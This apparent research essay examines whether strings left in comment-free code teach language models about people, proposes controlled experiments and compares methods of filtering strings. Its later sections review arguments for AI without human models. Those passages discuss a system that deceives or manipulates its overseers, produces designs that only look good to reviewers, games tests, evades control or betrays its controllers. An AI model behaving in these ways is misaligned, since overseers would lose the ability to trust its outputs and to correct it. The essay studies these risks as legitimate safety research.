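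The BabyLM corpus should be a better source of information about people than Java strings are. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) describes it as mostly transcribed speech, modelled on what children hear up to the age of 13. In conversation, people ask for things, refuse, complain and explain themselves, and the next speaker's reply shows how they were understood. Java strings usually have no reply, and many of their 105 million tokens are codes or repeated messages. If 1% of those tokens depended on somebody's motives or beliefs, they would amount to only about a hundredth of the BabyLM budget.

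One advantage of strings over a transcript is that the surrounding code often shows exactly when they apply. If `customer.age() < 18` appears above "You must be 18 or over to buy wine", a model can connect the sentence with a precise condition. This may help it learn rules, but it offers little help with learning people's motives, such as why the customer wanted the wine.

If models trained on 100 million words of conversation do little better than guessing on questions about the world, a model trained on the strings from 14,436 Java projects would probably do no better. But large developers use much bigger corpora. The strings in a trillion tokens of comment-free code would be about 750 times the BabyLM budget, and at that size even a low concentration of useful text could be enough for a model to learn about people.

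### How likely each kind of knowledge is

A model would almost certainly learn some English from a large amount of leftover text. The foreign-language studies show that models pick up languages from small shares of their data, and the BabyLM results show that 100 million words can teach a good deal of grammar. The model's English would probably be odd, though, because error messages and labels contain many commands and clipped phrases but few stories. It might handle "File not found" well but struggle to connect "she" to a person mentioned three sentences earlier. It would also learn from English words in names in the code, so it would be hard to say how much of its English came from strings.

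A model's knowledge of human life would probably be patchy. The model would be most likely to learn facts that appear repeatedly in software, such as the names of countries, the fields on an application form or the minimum age for opening an account. It would also learn associations that are common in sample data, like the link between nurses and women's names. It would be more likely to miss facts that every user already knows, such as that people grieve when a relative dies, because programmers have no reason to write them down.

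A human model is the least likely of the three, but the evidence is also the weakest. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it encourages the model to represent what people think only where this improves the prediction. For most log messages, the surrounding code is more useful for prediction. In prompts and interface text, someone's feelings or likely mistakes may best explain the next words, as in an instruction not to argue with an upset customer. A model might still predict such text from word patterns, such as "upset" often coming before "do not argue", without representing anyone's state of mind.

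A model could also learn about programmers from the code itself, without any leftover text. Programmers make characteristic mistakes and follow particular habits, and a model that predicts code well may come to represent some of those habits even if every string is blank. An experiment on strings needs to separate this effect from what the strings contribute.

### An experiment that could decide the question

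The most direct test would train matched models on the same programs in different versions:

1. Code with comments, docstrings and strings.
2. Code without comments or docstrings.
3. Code without comments, docstrings or strings, with a placeholder where each string stood.

All three versions of the corpus should exclude documentation, discussions and records of changes, because that material makes StarCoder's results hard to interpret. Versions 1 and 2 should include localisation files and prompts because they are part of the leftover text. In version 3, the researchers would delete the localisation files and blank out the prompts.

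Removing comments and strings shrinks the corpus. In the Java count that treats each word as one token, the total fell from 1,807 million to 1,238 million without comments, and to 1,133 million without comments or strings. By that count, version 2 would have about 69% as many tokens as version 1, and version 3 about 63%. A fair comparison therefore needs two sets of runs, similar to the two settings that Petty and colleagues used. In one set, every model sees the same files, so the models trained on versions 2 and 3 get fewer tokens. In the other, extra code brings every model up to the same number of tokens. If a difference appears in both sets, the amount of training is unlikely to explain it.

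The tokenizer, which divides text into the units a model reads, can also give the model information about English. Uchiyama and colleagues used GPT-2's standard tokenizer, whose list of word pieces comes from ordinary web text. The list shows which strings of letters are common in English, though not what words mean. Building one tokenizer from version 3 and using it for all the models would remove this source of information.

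The tests should compare the probabilities that a model gives to sentences, as BLiMP does, so that the model doesn't have to follow instructions. This matters because the comment-free model had trouble with answer formats. The main results should come from the models before any further training, because a good score after extra training wouldn't prove that the model learned anything about people from its original data. *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (2020) found that, after extra training on the GLUE tasks, models first trained on some data without any human language did nearly as well as models first trained on text in a foreign language.

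An older experiment shows how large this effect can be. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained a network on Java with the comments removed to keep out natural language. They then froze most of the network, let it learn only a new Spanish vocabulary, and measured its perplexity on Spanish. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the network is choosing between, so lower is better.

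| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of matching symbols | 171 |
| Java without comments | 139 |

The Java network did best, but it could not reuse any Java words in the Spanish test because the researchers gave the two vocabularies separate codes. Even training on meaningless pairs of symbols produced most of the improvement. The networks carried over patterns of structure, such as an early item in a sequence determining a later one. In the proposed experiment, versions 2 and 3 have almost the same structure, so a difference in their results would mostly come from the content of the strings.

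| Kind of knowledge | Test |
|---|---|
| Command of English | BLiMP |
| Facts about human life and society | the parts of EWoK that involve people, and new questions on customs and institutions |
| Beliefs about groups of people | StereoSet |
| Human model | Implicatures, and new pairs about false beliefs, motives and mistakes |

Some of the new pairs should use words that are common in software, so that a model doesn't fail just because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. For example, one situation could be "Maria thinks her payment failed, but it went through", and the other "Maria thinks her payment went through, but it failed". The model would then compare two endings, "She pays again" and "She closes the page". A different ending is more likely in each situation, so a model gains nothing by always preferring the same one. To do well, it has to consider what Maria believes as well as what happened.

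With 10,000 pairs, the margin of error around a score of 50% is about one percentage point. That would be small enough to distinguish 50% from a score like the 58.4% in the BabyLM competition, and to detect differences of a few points between versions.

A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret without knowing how sensitive the experiment was. Researchers could check this by planting invented facts in the strings of versions 1 and 2. For example, they could invent a country where the youngest child inherits the house and mention that custom in 10 error messages, then mention a second invented custom in 100 and a third in 1,000. If the models learned only the third, they probably would not have learned real facts with fewer mentions either.

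The experiment would need only modest computing by the standards of AI research. Aryabumi and colleagues report that training a model of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens took 4,736 chip-hours on TPUs, Google's processors for AI. Five runs of each version would take about 71,000 chip-hours, or a month on 100 chips, and the second set of runs would at most double that. At the Java proportion, version 2 would contain about 15 billion tokens of strings, or 150 times the BabyLM budget.

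If version 2 scored higher than version 3 on false beliefs and motives, it would be learning something like a model of people from the strings. If it scored higher only on BLiMP, it would be learning English from them. If version 3 also did better than guessing on questions about people, the most likely sources would be names and programmers' habits, and removing strings would not be enough. The most informative comparison would be worth repeating with a larger model, since larger models memorise more and may also learn from rarer text. Aryabumi and colleagues report 13,824 chip-hours per run for a model of 2.8 billion parameters.

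## Can the strings be removed too, and at what cost?

Removing every string from a training corpus is easy, because a parser finds strings as reliably as comments. But programs depend on some strings, such as database queries, and a model can't learn to write these if it is never trained on them. Most of the methods below are meant to remove the sentences and keep the strings that programs need. All of them leave the English in function and variable names.

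### Replacing every string

The simplest method puts the same placeholder wherever a string stood. After comment removal, it turns the account-closing program into this:

```js
function closeAccount(account, requester) {
  if (!requester.isSpouse && !requester.isChild) {
    throw new Error("STR");
  }
  account.open = false;
  log.info("STR", account.id);
}

const notice = "STR";

test("STR", () => {
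  expect(() => closeAccount(account, stranger)).toThrow();
});
```

The remaining 32 words of prose are gone. Nothing in the code now indicates that anyone has died or that the stranger lied. A reader can still work out that only a spouse or child may close the account, because `isSpouse` and `isChild` are in the condition.

The developer changes only the training copy, so the real program keeps working, but the model learns to write placeholders. The code completion tool in *IntelliCode Compose* turns each placeholder into an empty string, and the programmer jumps to it with the Tab key and types the text. This is a small nuisance for someone finishing a line, but a system that writes whole programs on its own would need another source for its messages.

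This method also misses text that isn't in quotation marks, such as the visible text of web pages and the steps of Gherkin scenarios. A developer would have to handle those files separately.

### Strings that a program needs

Replacing the condolence message does no harm to the program's logic. Replacing any of these strings does:

| Kind of string | Example | Effect of a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
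| Database query | `"SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE open = 1"` | The database rejects the command |
| Search pattern | `"[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}"` | The program stops recognising dates |
| Format string | `"Account %s closed"` | The account number has no slot to go in |
| Dictionary key | `customer["next_of_kin"]` | The program looks up the wrong entry |
| Protocol word | `"POST"` | The server rejects the request |

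A dictionary stores each value under a key, and the keys have to differ. The invented record for Maria Lopez has four keys (name, age, job and bio). If all four become "STR", a program that loads the record will usually keep only the last value.

Broken programs matter most to developers who run the code during training, for example to reward a model when its tests pass. But removing strings also takes useful text out of the training data for models that never run the code. The data would still include thousands of programs that send queries to databases, but not the queries themselves.

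Some of these strings also contain facts about people, such as the key `next_of_kin` or a query that selects customers who have withdrawn their consent. Format strings combine a slot for the program to fill with words for people to read. A tool could keep the slot and replace the words on either side with `STR`, giving `"STR %s STR"`.

### Keeping the commonest strings

*IntelliCode Compose* keeps the 200 most frequent strings in each programming language, such as "POST", "en" and "default", and replaces the rest. These 200 account for 18% of the strings in its Python data, 13% in C# and 20% in JavaScript and TypeScript. It also keeps the 50 most frequent search patterns in JavaScript and TypeScript, which cover 17% of the patterns there.

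The developers did this to keep passwords and personal details out of the model's suggestions. A string that occurs in one project is much more likely to be a password than one that occurs in thousands. *CodeCompletion token*, the instructions for some of the data in CodeXGLUE, a set of tests for code models, gives the similar reason that programmers sometimes leave names, phone numbers and network addresses in their code. The instructions are to keep the 200 most frequent strings and the 30 most frequent numbers, and *MultiCoder* (2022) describes a code model whose developers did the same.

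This rule would almost certainly remove all four strings in the account-closing program. Frequency is only a rough guide to what a string reveals about people, since a phrase such as "Forgot your password?" is common but still based on a guess about the reader. But one person can read a list of 200 strings in a few minutes and strike out any sentences, and the list stays that length however large the corpus grows.

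The list keeps protocol words and little else. More than 80% of the Python strings are outside it, including most of the keys and queries specific to a single project. `next_of_kin` would be removed along with the condolences.

*CodeXGLUE* (2021), the paper that introduced the tests, gives a different rule for the completion data: remove comments and empty every string longer than 15 characters. This rule keeps "Wrong password" but empties the query and the date pattern in the table above. Studies do not always report such rules. Babii and colleagues found out late that an earlier study they wanted to match had emptied its longer strings without documenting it.

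### Numbering the strings

A tool can replace each string with a numbered placeholder instead of using the same placeholder for all of them. The account-closing program would then contain `throw new Error("STR1")`, `log.info("STR2", account.id)` and so on. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge through Task Augmentation for Front-End JavaScript Code Generation* (2022) describes a similar method, used to make a small dataset easier to learn from. Where a string contained variables, its pieces were replaced separately.

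Numbering the strings still shows which ones are the same. If one function sets an account's status to "closed" and another checks for "closed", both strings become "STR5" and a model can still detect the connection. Maria Lopez's four keys also stay distinct, because each gets its own number.

If the developer keeps a table outside the corpus that matches each number to its string, software can put the strings back whenever a program has to run. But the model isn't trained on the table, so it still can't learn to write the queries and search patterns that were in those strings.

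A model would learn very little about people from the numbers. It might detect that the same message follows several checks on a customer's relatives, but it could not determine what the message was.

### Letting a classifier choose

A more selective method blanks only the strings that a classifier labels as natural language. The detectors that could count human-readable text could also do this. In the account-closing program, a good detector should blank the condolences, the rule about spouses and the test name. It might keep the log message, since the detector by Mäntylä and colleagues did not classify log text as natural language.

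The hardest cases are strings that are both prose and data. A program might store "awaiting next of kin" as an account's status and compare it with a value in the database. A classifier would probably blank the string because it reads like prose, and the comparison would then fail.

A classifier could also select text by subject, such as people, whether or not it is prose. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) did this for medicine, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier scores each token using the text on both sides, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Log messages contain similarly ambiguous words, such as "family" and "consumer", which may refer to people or to software.

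Earlier safety work mostly filtered whole documents. Removing strings that way would discard a great deal of code, because they are scattered through ordinary source files. Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens damaged medical ability as much as filtering documents did, but did less damage to ability in the neighbouring subject of biology.

They also found that classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. People could therefore label whole strings, which is much quicker than labelling each word.

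### Counting the classifier's mistakes

If a classifier missed 1% of the text it should remove, about a million of the roughly 105 million tokens in the Java corpus's strings would be left, assuming all the strings are prose. If half are, the figure is about 500,000. In the hypothetical trillion-token corpus, it would be 750 million.

A miss rate of 1% may be optimistic. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. That figure combines misses and false alarms, and some of the labels were wrong, so it doesn't transfer directly to strings. If a string classifier missed 11%, it would leave about 11.6 million tokens in the Java corpus.

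Mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A classifier that misses a sentence once will probably miss it wherever it appears in similar code. A polite phrase that thousands of shops copied from one another could therefore survive in all of them, and models memorise repeated text most readily.

To test how much their classifier's accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random and trained models on the results. Even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective, though further increases did less additional harm. They also warn that models much larger than theirs might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

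The usual remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes even slightly suspicious text. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The more aggressive filters reduced medical ability more and also somewhat reduced ability in everything else, though larger models were better at learning the other subjects from the remaining text.

For strings, a lower threshold means more damaged programs. Suppose a file contains 30 strings that the program needs, and the classifier wrongly blanks 1% of such strings. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 survive is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so about one such file in four would lose a string it needs. With 100 needed strings, the chance of at least one loss is 63%, and for a project with 1,000, a loss is almost certain.

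The tool could limit this damage by numbering the strings that the classifier rejects, so that a developer can restore them before running the program. A wrongly rejected string would then deprive the model of one example without breaking the program.

### Dropping localisation files

A developer can leave out localisation files by excluding their file types. This removes large amounts of text at once without changing the contents of any file. But it doesn't remove the condolences in the JavaScript program above, because they are in the code itself.

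In a gettext project, leaving out the `.po` files removes only the translations, since the English messages are also in the code. Removal works better in an Android app, where leaving out the `strings.xml` files removes the message in every language and leaves one suggestive name, `R.string.condolence`.

Filtering out translations by file extension alone would also remove other files, because Android apps use `.xml` for screen layouts too, and web projects use `.json` for settings. A filter that also checks file and folder names would be more accurate, since an Android app normally keeps its French text in a folder called `values-fr`. It would still miss text in projects that organize their files unusually. Removing the English originals as well would require combining the filter with one of the methods for strings.

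### Reading strings without predicting them

The last method, loss masking, leaves every string in place. Training normally adjusts a model to make each correct token more likely. Loss masking skips that adjustment for tokens the developer chooses, but the model still reads those tokens and uses them to predict later ones.

A parser can mark all the string tokens, so no classifier is needed. The program stays whole, and the queries, keys and patterns remain in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to write them. A developer would therefore probably want to exempt at least the common ones.

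A model can still learn from masked text. If the test name "refuses a stranger who claims to be the widow" is masked, the model isn't trained to predict "widow", but it is still trained to predict `stranger` and `toThrow` on the next line. The name helps with both, since it contains "stranger" and "refuses" suggests that the code should raise an error. Training therefore encourages the model to represent what the name means, at least as far as the meaning affects the code. It would do less to encourage the model to represent why a stranger would pretend to be the widow, since "refuses" is enough to predict the error.

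Rathi and Radford raised this possibility and compared masking with a stricter method they called removal. Removal replaces each unwanted token with a marker that means something is hidden, so the model can't read it either. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with documents and tokens filtered in these ways.

Removal made the largest model much worse at predicting medical text. An ordinary model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine.

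In a further test, Rathi and Radford gave each of the largest models extra training on medical text and measured how much it needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model trained with removal needed about four times as much text as the one trained with masking, which suggests that the masked model had already learned part of the subject from reading medical text.

Masking may be enough if the only goal is to keep a model from writing certain sentences. Hiding the text is safer if the concern is the model representing what people want or believe, because it could do that without being able to write a condolence message.

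The figure of 7,000 probably doesn't apply to strings. Medicine has its own vocabulary, which the filter could remove wherever it appeared, but a filter for strings leaves words such as "spouse" and "stranger" elsewhere in the program.

After training to decline medical questions, the models trained with removal declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in declining ordinary requests. A model that has never seen interface text might similarly learn to recognise when a program needs it and leave the writing to a person or another system.

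### How much worse do code models become?

Babii and colleagues trained some of the first large language models of code with and without strings. They used LSTMs, an older type of network, and a training set of 10,106 Java projects with the comments removed. In the table below, bits per token measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Byte-pair merges | Strings | Passes through the data | Bits per token | Minutes per pass |
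|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | removed | 3 | 3.59 | 375 |
| 5,000 | kept | 1.5 | 3.84 | 406 |
| 10,000 | removed | 1 | 4.22 | 670 |
| 10,000 | kept | 1.5 | 4.06 | 709 |

In each pair, the model that went through the data more times did better, whether or not it had strings. The models with strings also had to predict those strings, which are probably harder to predict than code. The results therefore don't show whether strings helped or hurt. All four models scored between 0.78 and 0.80 on a completion test where 1 means the correct token was always the model's first suggestion. The clearest drawback of keeping the strings was that each pass was 6% to 8% slower.

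*UniXcoder* (2022) describes a newer code model, including a version trained without comments. Removing comments lowered the share of code lines completed exactly from 43.12% to 42.18% for Python and from 32.90% to 32.20% for Java. These drops are small, given that comments contain several times as much text as strings. But comments don't affect what a program does, so this result may not predict the effect of removing strings such as queries and keys.

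The tests came from CodeXGLUE, where the rules described above had already removed long or rare strings from the completion data, so a model that had never learned to write a database query would lose few marks. A more revealing test would ask models to write programs that need a particular query, pattern or key, then run them to see whether they work.

I expect removing the strings to cause a small loss on ordinary code and a large one on code that communicates with databases, web servers or other programs. Replacing the sentences with numbers and leaving the queries readable should avoid most of that loss, if the two can be told apart.

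### What is left in the names

Removing every comment and string still leaves the identifiers. Babii and colleagues cite an older estimate that identifiers make up 70% of source code. That figure is probably a share of characters, since names, numbers and strings together make up at most 41% of Java tokens in Rahman's counts.

Nearly all of these names seem to be English. Buzatu split names such as `closeAccount` into separate words before running the language detectors, which classed about 97.8% of the results as English. Spanish was second at about 0.5%. As with strings, the true share of English is uncertain, but it is far larger than that of any other language.

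After Babii and colleagues removed the comments and strings, split compound words and broke numbers into digits, the Java corpus still contained about 505,000 distinct words. Many must be abbreviations, misspellings and technical terms, but the vocabulary is still large enough to include the words that programmers use for customers, patients, spouses and debts.

After the strings are removed from the account-closing program, a reader can still learn from the names who may close an account, but not about the death, the condolences or the lie. This may be fairly typical, since programmers name the things a program has to check and seldom need a variable for an emotion such as grief. Tests are an exception. In pytest, the test name about the stranger and the widow would be an identifier, so none of the methods for strings would remove it.

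A tool could rename the identifiers too, turning `isSpouse` into `v1` throughout a project. Babii and colleagues decided against replacing names with placeholders because no one could then recover the originals, and *IntelliCode Compose* kept names so that its suggestions would fit the surrounding code. Names that a program shares with outside software, such as `toThrow`, have to stay as they are or the program will stop working.

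## Does the leftover text defeat the reasons for wanting such a corpus?

Whether the leftover text matters depends on why a developer wanted a technical corpus. The test name about a widow may help a system trying to deceive a bank clerk, but not one trying to get an engineer to approve a faulty bridge design. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives several reasons for keeping knowledge of people out of AI systems, and a 2020 proposal, STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), builds on it. Neither mentions comments or the use of source code as training data, so applying their reasons to code is an inference.

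### Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in early 2019 about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Much safety research aimed to have such a system learn what people want from their stated preferences, behaviour or approval. They suggest that researchers put more effort into designs that work without human models, alongside the usual ones, but say their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

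They mostly discuss human models that designers build on purpose, whereas a model trained on code would form one only as a by-product. But they also hope to make AI systems less likely to develop human models by default, and they expect a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to do so than one trained on text and video made by people. Source code falls somewhere between the two, since people write it, but mostly about machines. Randomly generated programs would be a cleaner source because they would contain no messages.

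Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a system without human models would be hard to use. Someone would have to turn what people want into tasks that don't refer to people, and explicit task descriptions tend to leave out things people care about. Even a system that could prove any theorem would not obviously make the future better. Modelling people may also be the best way to get good performance, because some human thinking is worth copying.

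They also admit that even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain a little information about whoever set them, a difficulty that applies directly to code. A puzzle reflects its designer, and a transport network is for passengers. Likewise, a program that closes accounts shows that people have accounts and sometimes want them closed, even if every string is removed.

### Checking the system's work

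Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design a new city's mass transit. They first test the AI system on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the engineers should trust these designs more if the AI system has no human model. A system that knows what people approve of may produce designs that suit the engineers' tastes, and a design that only looks good may be easier to produce than one that is good.

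Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An accepted design then has a 90% chance of being good (0.45 out of 0.50). If the system learns what reviewers overlook and gets 60% of its bad designs accepted, the chance that an accepted design is good falls to 60% (0.45 out of 0.75).

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse guide to what the student knows. They want an independent audit, in which the system's output depends as little as possible on how its judges think.

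For an audit to be independent, the system must have no model of its reviewers, including what persuades them and what they miss. Facts about society mostly don't threaten that independence, and a transit designer needs many of them, such as when people travel to work. Log messages and the labels on shop buttons reveal little about reviewers, but many prompts stored in source code list the faults that developers object to.

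If the system writes programs, the comparison with past tests is almost literal, because programmers check programs by running tests, and repositories contain those tests. A model trained on them can learn which inputs programmers usually try and which they usually don't. Replacing the strings would remove some test names but leave most of the checks. Deleting the tests would remove the checks, but also good information about what programs should do. The leftover text is therefore probably a small part of the audit problem when the task is programming.

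A perfectly clean corpus would not solve that problem either. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that engineers who keep rejecting and adjusting a system until its designs look right are also selecting for designs that fool them. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for approval every time it produces a design.

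### When something goes wrong

Kumar and Garrabrant's second reason is that programmers make mistakes, even when they have a sound theory of safety. A faulty system that knows a lot about what people want could do more harm than one that knows about puzzles.

One of their examples is a system that pursues the opposite of its intended goal because someone got a plus or minus sign wrong. The error would do little harm if the goal was to solve puzzles, but the result could be terrible if it was to satisfy human preferences. Leftover text does contain information about preferences. For instance, a warning before an album is deleted suggests that people regret losing photos. But training on code rewards a model for predicting the next token, and including such warnings doesn't make human happiness the goal. The danger would come from later training that based a goal on what the model had learned.

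Another reason for wanting such a corpus is the worry that a system that accurately represents people's values, and cares about them, gives others a reason to threaten to harm people unless it cooperates. Reading condolence messages in the leftover text would not by itself make a system care about the bereaved, so the text has little effect on this risk.

The leftover text has more effect on the risk of manipulation. A good psychological model of the people who might stop it would help a system hide its activities or break into a secure network. Kumar and Garrabrant describe designs that model humans as very close to designs that manipulate them, so a small error could turn a system that understands people into one that exploits them.

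The log message "Account %s closed" hardly brings a model any closer to manipulating people, and a million similar messages probably wouldn't either. But the prompts about bereaved relatives and about posing as Sophia each connect a person's state of mind with a way to exploit it, so a few thousand like them could matter more than gigabytes of logs.

However, the people in these prompts are customers, while a system trying to escape control would have to deceive engineers and security staff. Some tactics, such as withholding information until asked, would probably work on both groups. Others depend on loneliness or grief and may be of little use against a code reviewer.

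### Simulated people and unexpected agents

Two more of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons depend on a system building something like a person inside itself. Mistreating a computation that could feel pain would be wrong, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such mistreatment "mind crime". Systems that model people seem more likely to run such computations, because people are the clearest examples of beings that feel pain.

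Commands, labels and brief biographical details seem to contain far too little information to produce a simulation that detailed. For example, Sophia's prompt uses three adjectives to describe her. Fluency in English and facts about society would not be enough either, since a system can contain the fact that people grieve without reproducing grief.

Kumar and Garrabrant also suggest that a system trained to predict people's preferences may develop parts that pursue goals of their own, because people pursue goals. They think this increases the risk only slightly.

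Removing strings from a code corpus would do little to keep a model from learning about goal-directed behavior. Programmers pursue goals when they write code, so a model that predicts code well is predicting the work of goal-directed agents, with or without strings. Public code also includes chess engines and route planners, and a model can learn from their logic how to search for the best action even if their strings are removed.

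### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) cites Kumar and Garrabrant for a fuller argument for avoiding human models. In Hubinger's version of STEM AI, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which examine the model's internal workings, to check that its computation involves nothing outside this "sandbox".

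Unlike a sorting algorithm, an age check in a wine shop isn't an abstract engineering problem. Training on ordinary repositories would bring many such checks into the sandbox, along with the messages that explain them, which would complicate the second part of the proposal. If a model had never encountered people, any sign that it was representing them would be a warning. But a model trained on messages to widows would sometimes represent a customer for innocent reasons, and an inspector would have to work out which representations were innocent.

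Hubinger judges each of his 11 proposals on the same four questions:

| Question | His answer for STEM AI |
|---|---|
| If a model fully pursued its training objective, would the result be good? | Probably not. The most capable such systems would tend to have goals that conflict with people's. |
| Can training ensure that the model pursues that objective? | Unclear. A model that thinks only about technical problems could create other models that don't. |
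| Could developers afford to train it without losing their lead? | It depends on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. |
| Would it do what people want advanced AI for? | This may be its biggest weakness, although advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be hugely valuable. |

The second answer is a particular problem for code. A system that writes programs can create other models more easily than a theorem prover can, and public repositories contain many programs that download text from the web and train a model on it. Blanking the strings might remove the web addresses, but the general method would remain in the code.

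To reduce the danger, Hubinger thinks developers could try either to stop the model from searching for ways to achieve goals at all, or to ensure that it chooses each output by a fixed standard without considering later consequences. He hopes that either would be easier without human models, since modelling an agent such as a person may make the system more like an agent itself. Knowing English or that banks exist would not obviously undermine that hope.

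He also points out that STEM AI could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. It could make powerful AI easier to build without making that AI safer. He suggests concentrating on technologies that might help indirectly, such as emulating a whole human brain in software, but is unsure this would work. The more a model learned about people from leftover text, the weaker the original argument for its safety would become, so even a model that learned only a little may not be a useful compromise.

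### Garrabrant and Shah's disagreement

Garrabrant revised his case in a conversation with Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind, published as an edited transcript in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He still thought that modelling people was close to manipulating them, but his main concern was now that an overseer could not tell the two apart by looking inside a system. He thought researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people with 20 years of serious effort. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers to deceive them from one that models them for a legitimate reason.

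If he is right, the easiest rule to enforce is that a system must not think about people at all. Leftover text would make that rule harder to enforce if it made thinking about people a normal part of programming. This would happen if a model pictured a grieving reader when it wrote "We are sorry for your loss", but not if it produced the sentence as a stock phrase. Counting words in the corpus cannot show which a model does.

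Shah preferred to rate human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that a system's position on the scale depends mainly on its task. Physics requires little knowledge of people, while sales and marketing require a lot. Software covers most of that range, since the same corpus could prepare a model to write a printer driver or a checkout page that persuades people to spend more. If Shah is right, a developer should worry more about which of those jobs the finished model will do than about a few condolence messages in the training data.

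How much a system learns about people also depends on how it is trained. Grades for results alone can be nearly independent of human psychology, but grading the reasoning too teaches the system more about the graders. Shah, who had not appreciated this before the conversation, illustrated it with made-up numbers. He said grading the reasoning might multiply the information about people tenfold for a physics system but add only 1% for a marketing system.

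Code is well suited to grading by results because a computer can run the tests. But a system could pass them through strange and possibly dangerous reasoning that nobody had corrected. Garrabrant recognised this as a real risk of his approach, and a different kind of risk from overseers being unable to recognise manipulation. He wanted researchers to study both.

The two men agreed that an approach without human models would probably not work. Shah thought a moderately superhuman technical system would be fairly safe, because a successful betrayal requires an understanding of people. He was more afraid of a vastly more capable one, which might seek resources and very quickly learn about the people who controlled those resources. Garrabrant replied that he did not want to rely on such systems forever. Leftover text would give a system a head start in learning about people, but this would matter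 less the faster the system could learn by itself.

### How clean does the corpus have to be?

If any leftover text defeated the purpose, a developer would have to reject nearly everything people have written, including code with no strings. Kumar and Garrabrant write that, if human modelling is a bad idea, "it is best to not do it at all", but they are discussing a choice between designs, and they accept that even abstract tasks leak some information. In the discussion after the conversation with Shah, a participant objected that merely sharing some information with people was too low a bar for counting as human modelling, and Garrabrant agreed that it should not be the test.

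A more moderate answer is that it depends on how much text is left. Christiano (2021) comes close to this view in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He considers a system that is meant to answer questions honestly but may find it easier to predict what a human would say. Hiding information about humans might make honesty the easier option. He thinks some information will inevitably leak through things people have made, and writes that "moderate amounts of leakage might be fine", although the situation would make him quite uncomfortable.

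Christiano does not recommend the method. He worries about safety that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He also argues that training a system to answer people's questions can reveal to it how those people see the world. A developer who trained a model on cleaned code and then taught it to answer programmers' questions could therefore undo part of the cleaning.

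It would also be hard to measure how much a model had learned. One idea discussed below Christiano's post is to use a second system to extract facts about people from the model. But if developers train the second system to answer questions about people, it may learn the facts itself, and its correct answers would then reveal nothing about the model. A limit on the total amount of text would also apply regardless of what the text is about.

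A better question may be whether the text helps an AI model humans. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI that may model minds only in approved ways and only up to a certain level of detail. Such an AI could still understand objects and technology extremely well. The entry allows for a possible exception that would let the AI understand some of its programmers' intentions, but not well enough to manipulate the programmers. A coding system would need a similar exception, because it has to know what a programmer wants a function to do.

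This answer fits most of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons better than a limit on the amount of text does, because those reasons depend on what a system can represent about minds. A developer who accepted it could keep "File not found" and "You must be 18 or over to buy wine", and remove confirmshaming buttons, prompts about persuasion and perhaps advice on what code reviewers miss. The weakness is that harmless fragments may add up. A model could learn from thousands of rules about fines, passwords and proof of identity that people try to avoid paying and sometimes lie about who they are.

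A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that restricting models of minds deserves much attention. The commenter argues that people would be unlikely to give up so much usefulness for safety, and that a system that became dangerous as soon as it thought about people would probably have some deeper fault. If so, removing the text might only delay finding that fault.

Strings may also make little difference because a model can get the same knowledge from other sources. Names such as `isSpouse` stay in the code, and a program's purpose shows something about the people who use it. People prompting the model add more with requests such as "Build a page that stops people cancelling their gym membership". Researchers who filtered text about biological threats out of training data found that their models could still use such information when the prompt included it.

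None of these authors makes that argument about strings. It is fairly convincing for facts about institutions, which often appear in names and conditions as well as in messages, but weaker for feelings and tactics, which names seldom convey. Users' requests also differ from training data because an overseer can read a request and refuse it, whereas the model can use knowledge from training in every task.

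### Even mathematics textbooks mention people

One objection to technical training data in general is that people wrote all of it, and it reveals things about their world. Mathematics textbooks contain examples and analogies from everyday life. An exercise on compound interest shows that people lend money and expect to be paid for it. A model trained on enough textbooks might learn a good deal about the world outside mathematics and perhaps develop goals concerning it.

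One reply is that a system can know about the world without having goals in it. A chess program trained only to win games gains nothing by considering anything beyond the board. A system rewarded only for correct proofs would likewise have no reason to act on what it had learned about moneylenders.

This reply works for chess and formal proofs because designers can define success without mentioning the outside world. They can't easily do that for a cancer treatment, which succeeds if patients recover. A system that designs treatments has to account for the effects of its proposals, and if people judge those proposals, it has a reason to account for the judges too. Training only on mathematics books, with the obvious references to the world removed, would probably produce a narrower system, but it is unclear how much useful work it could do.

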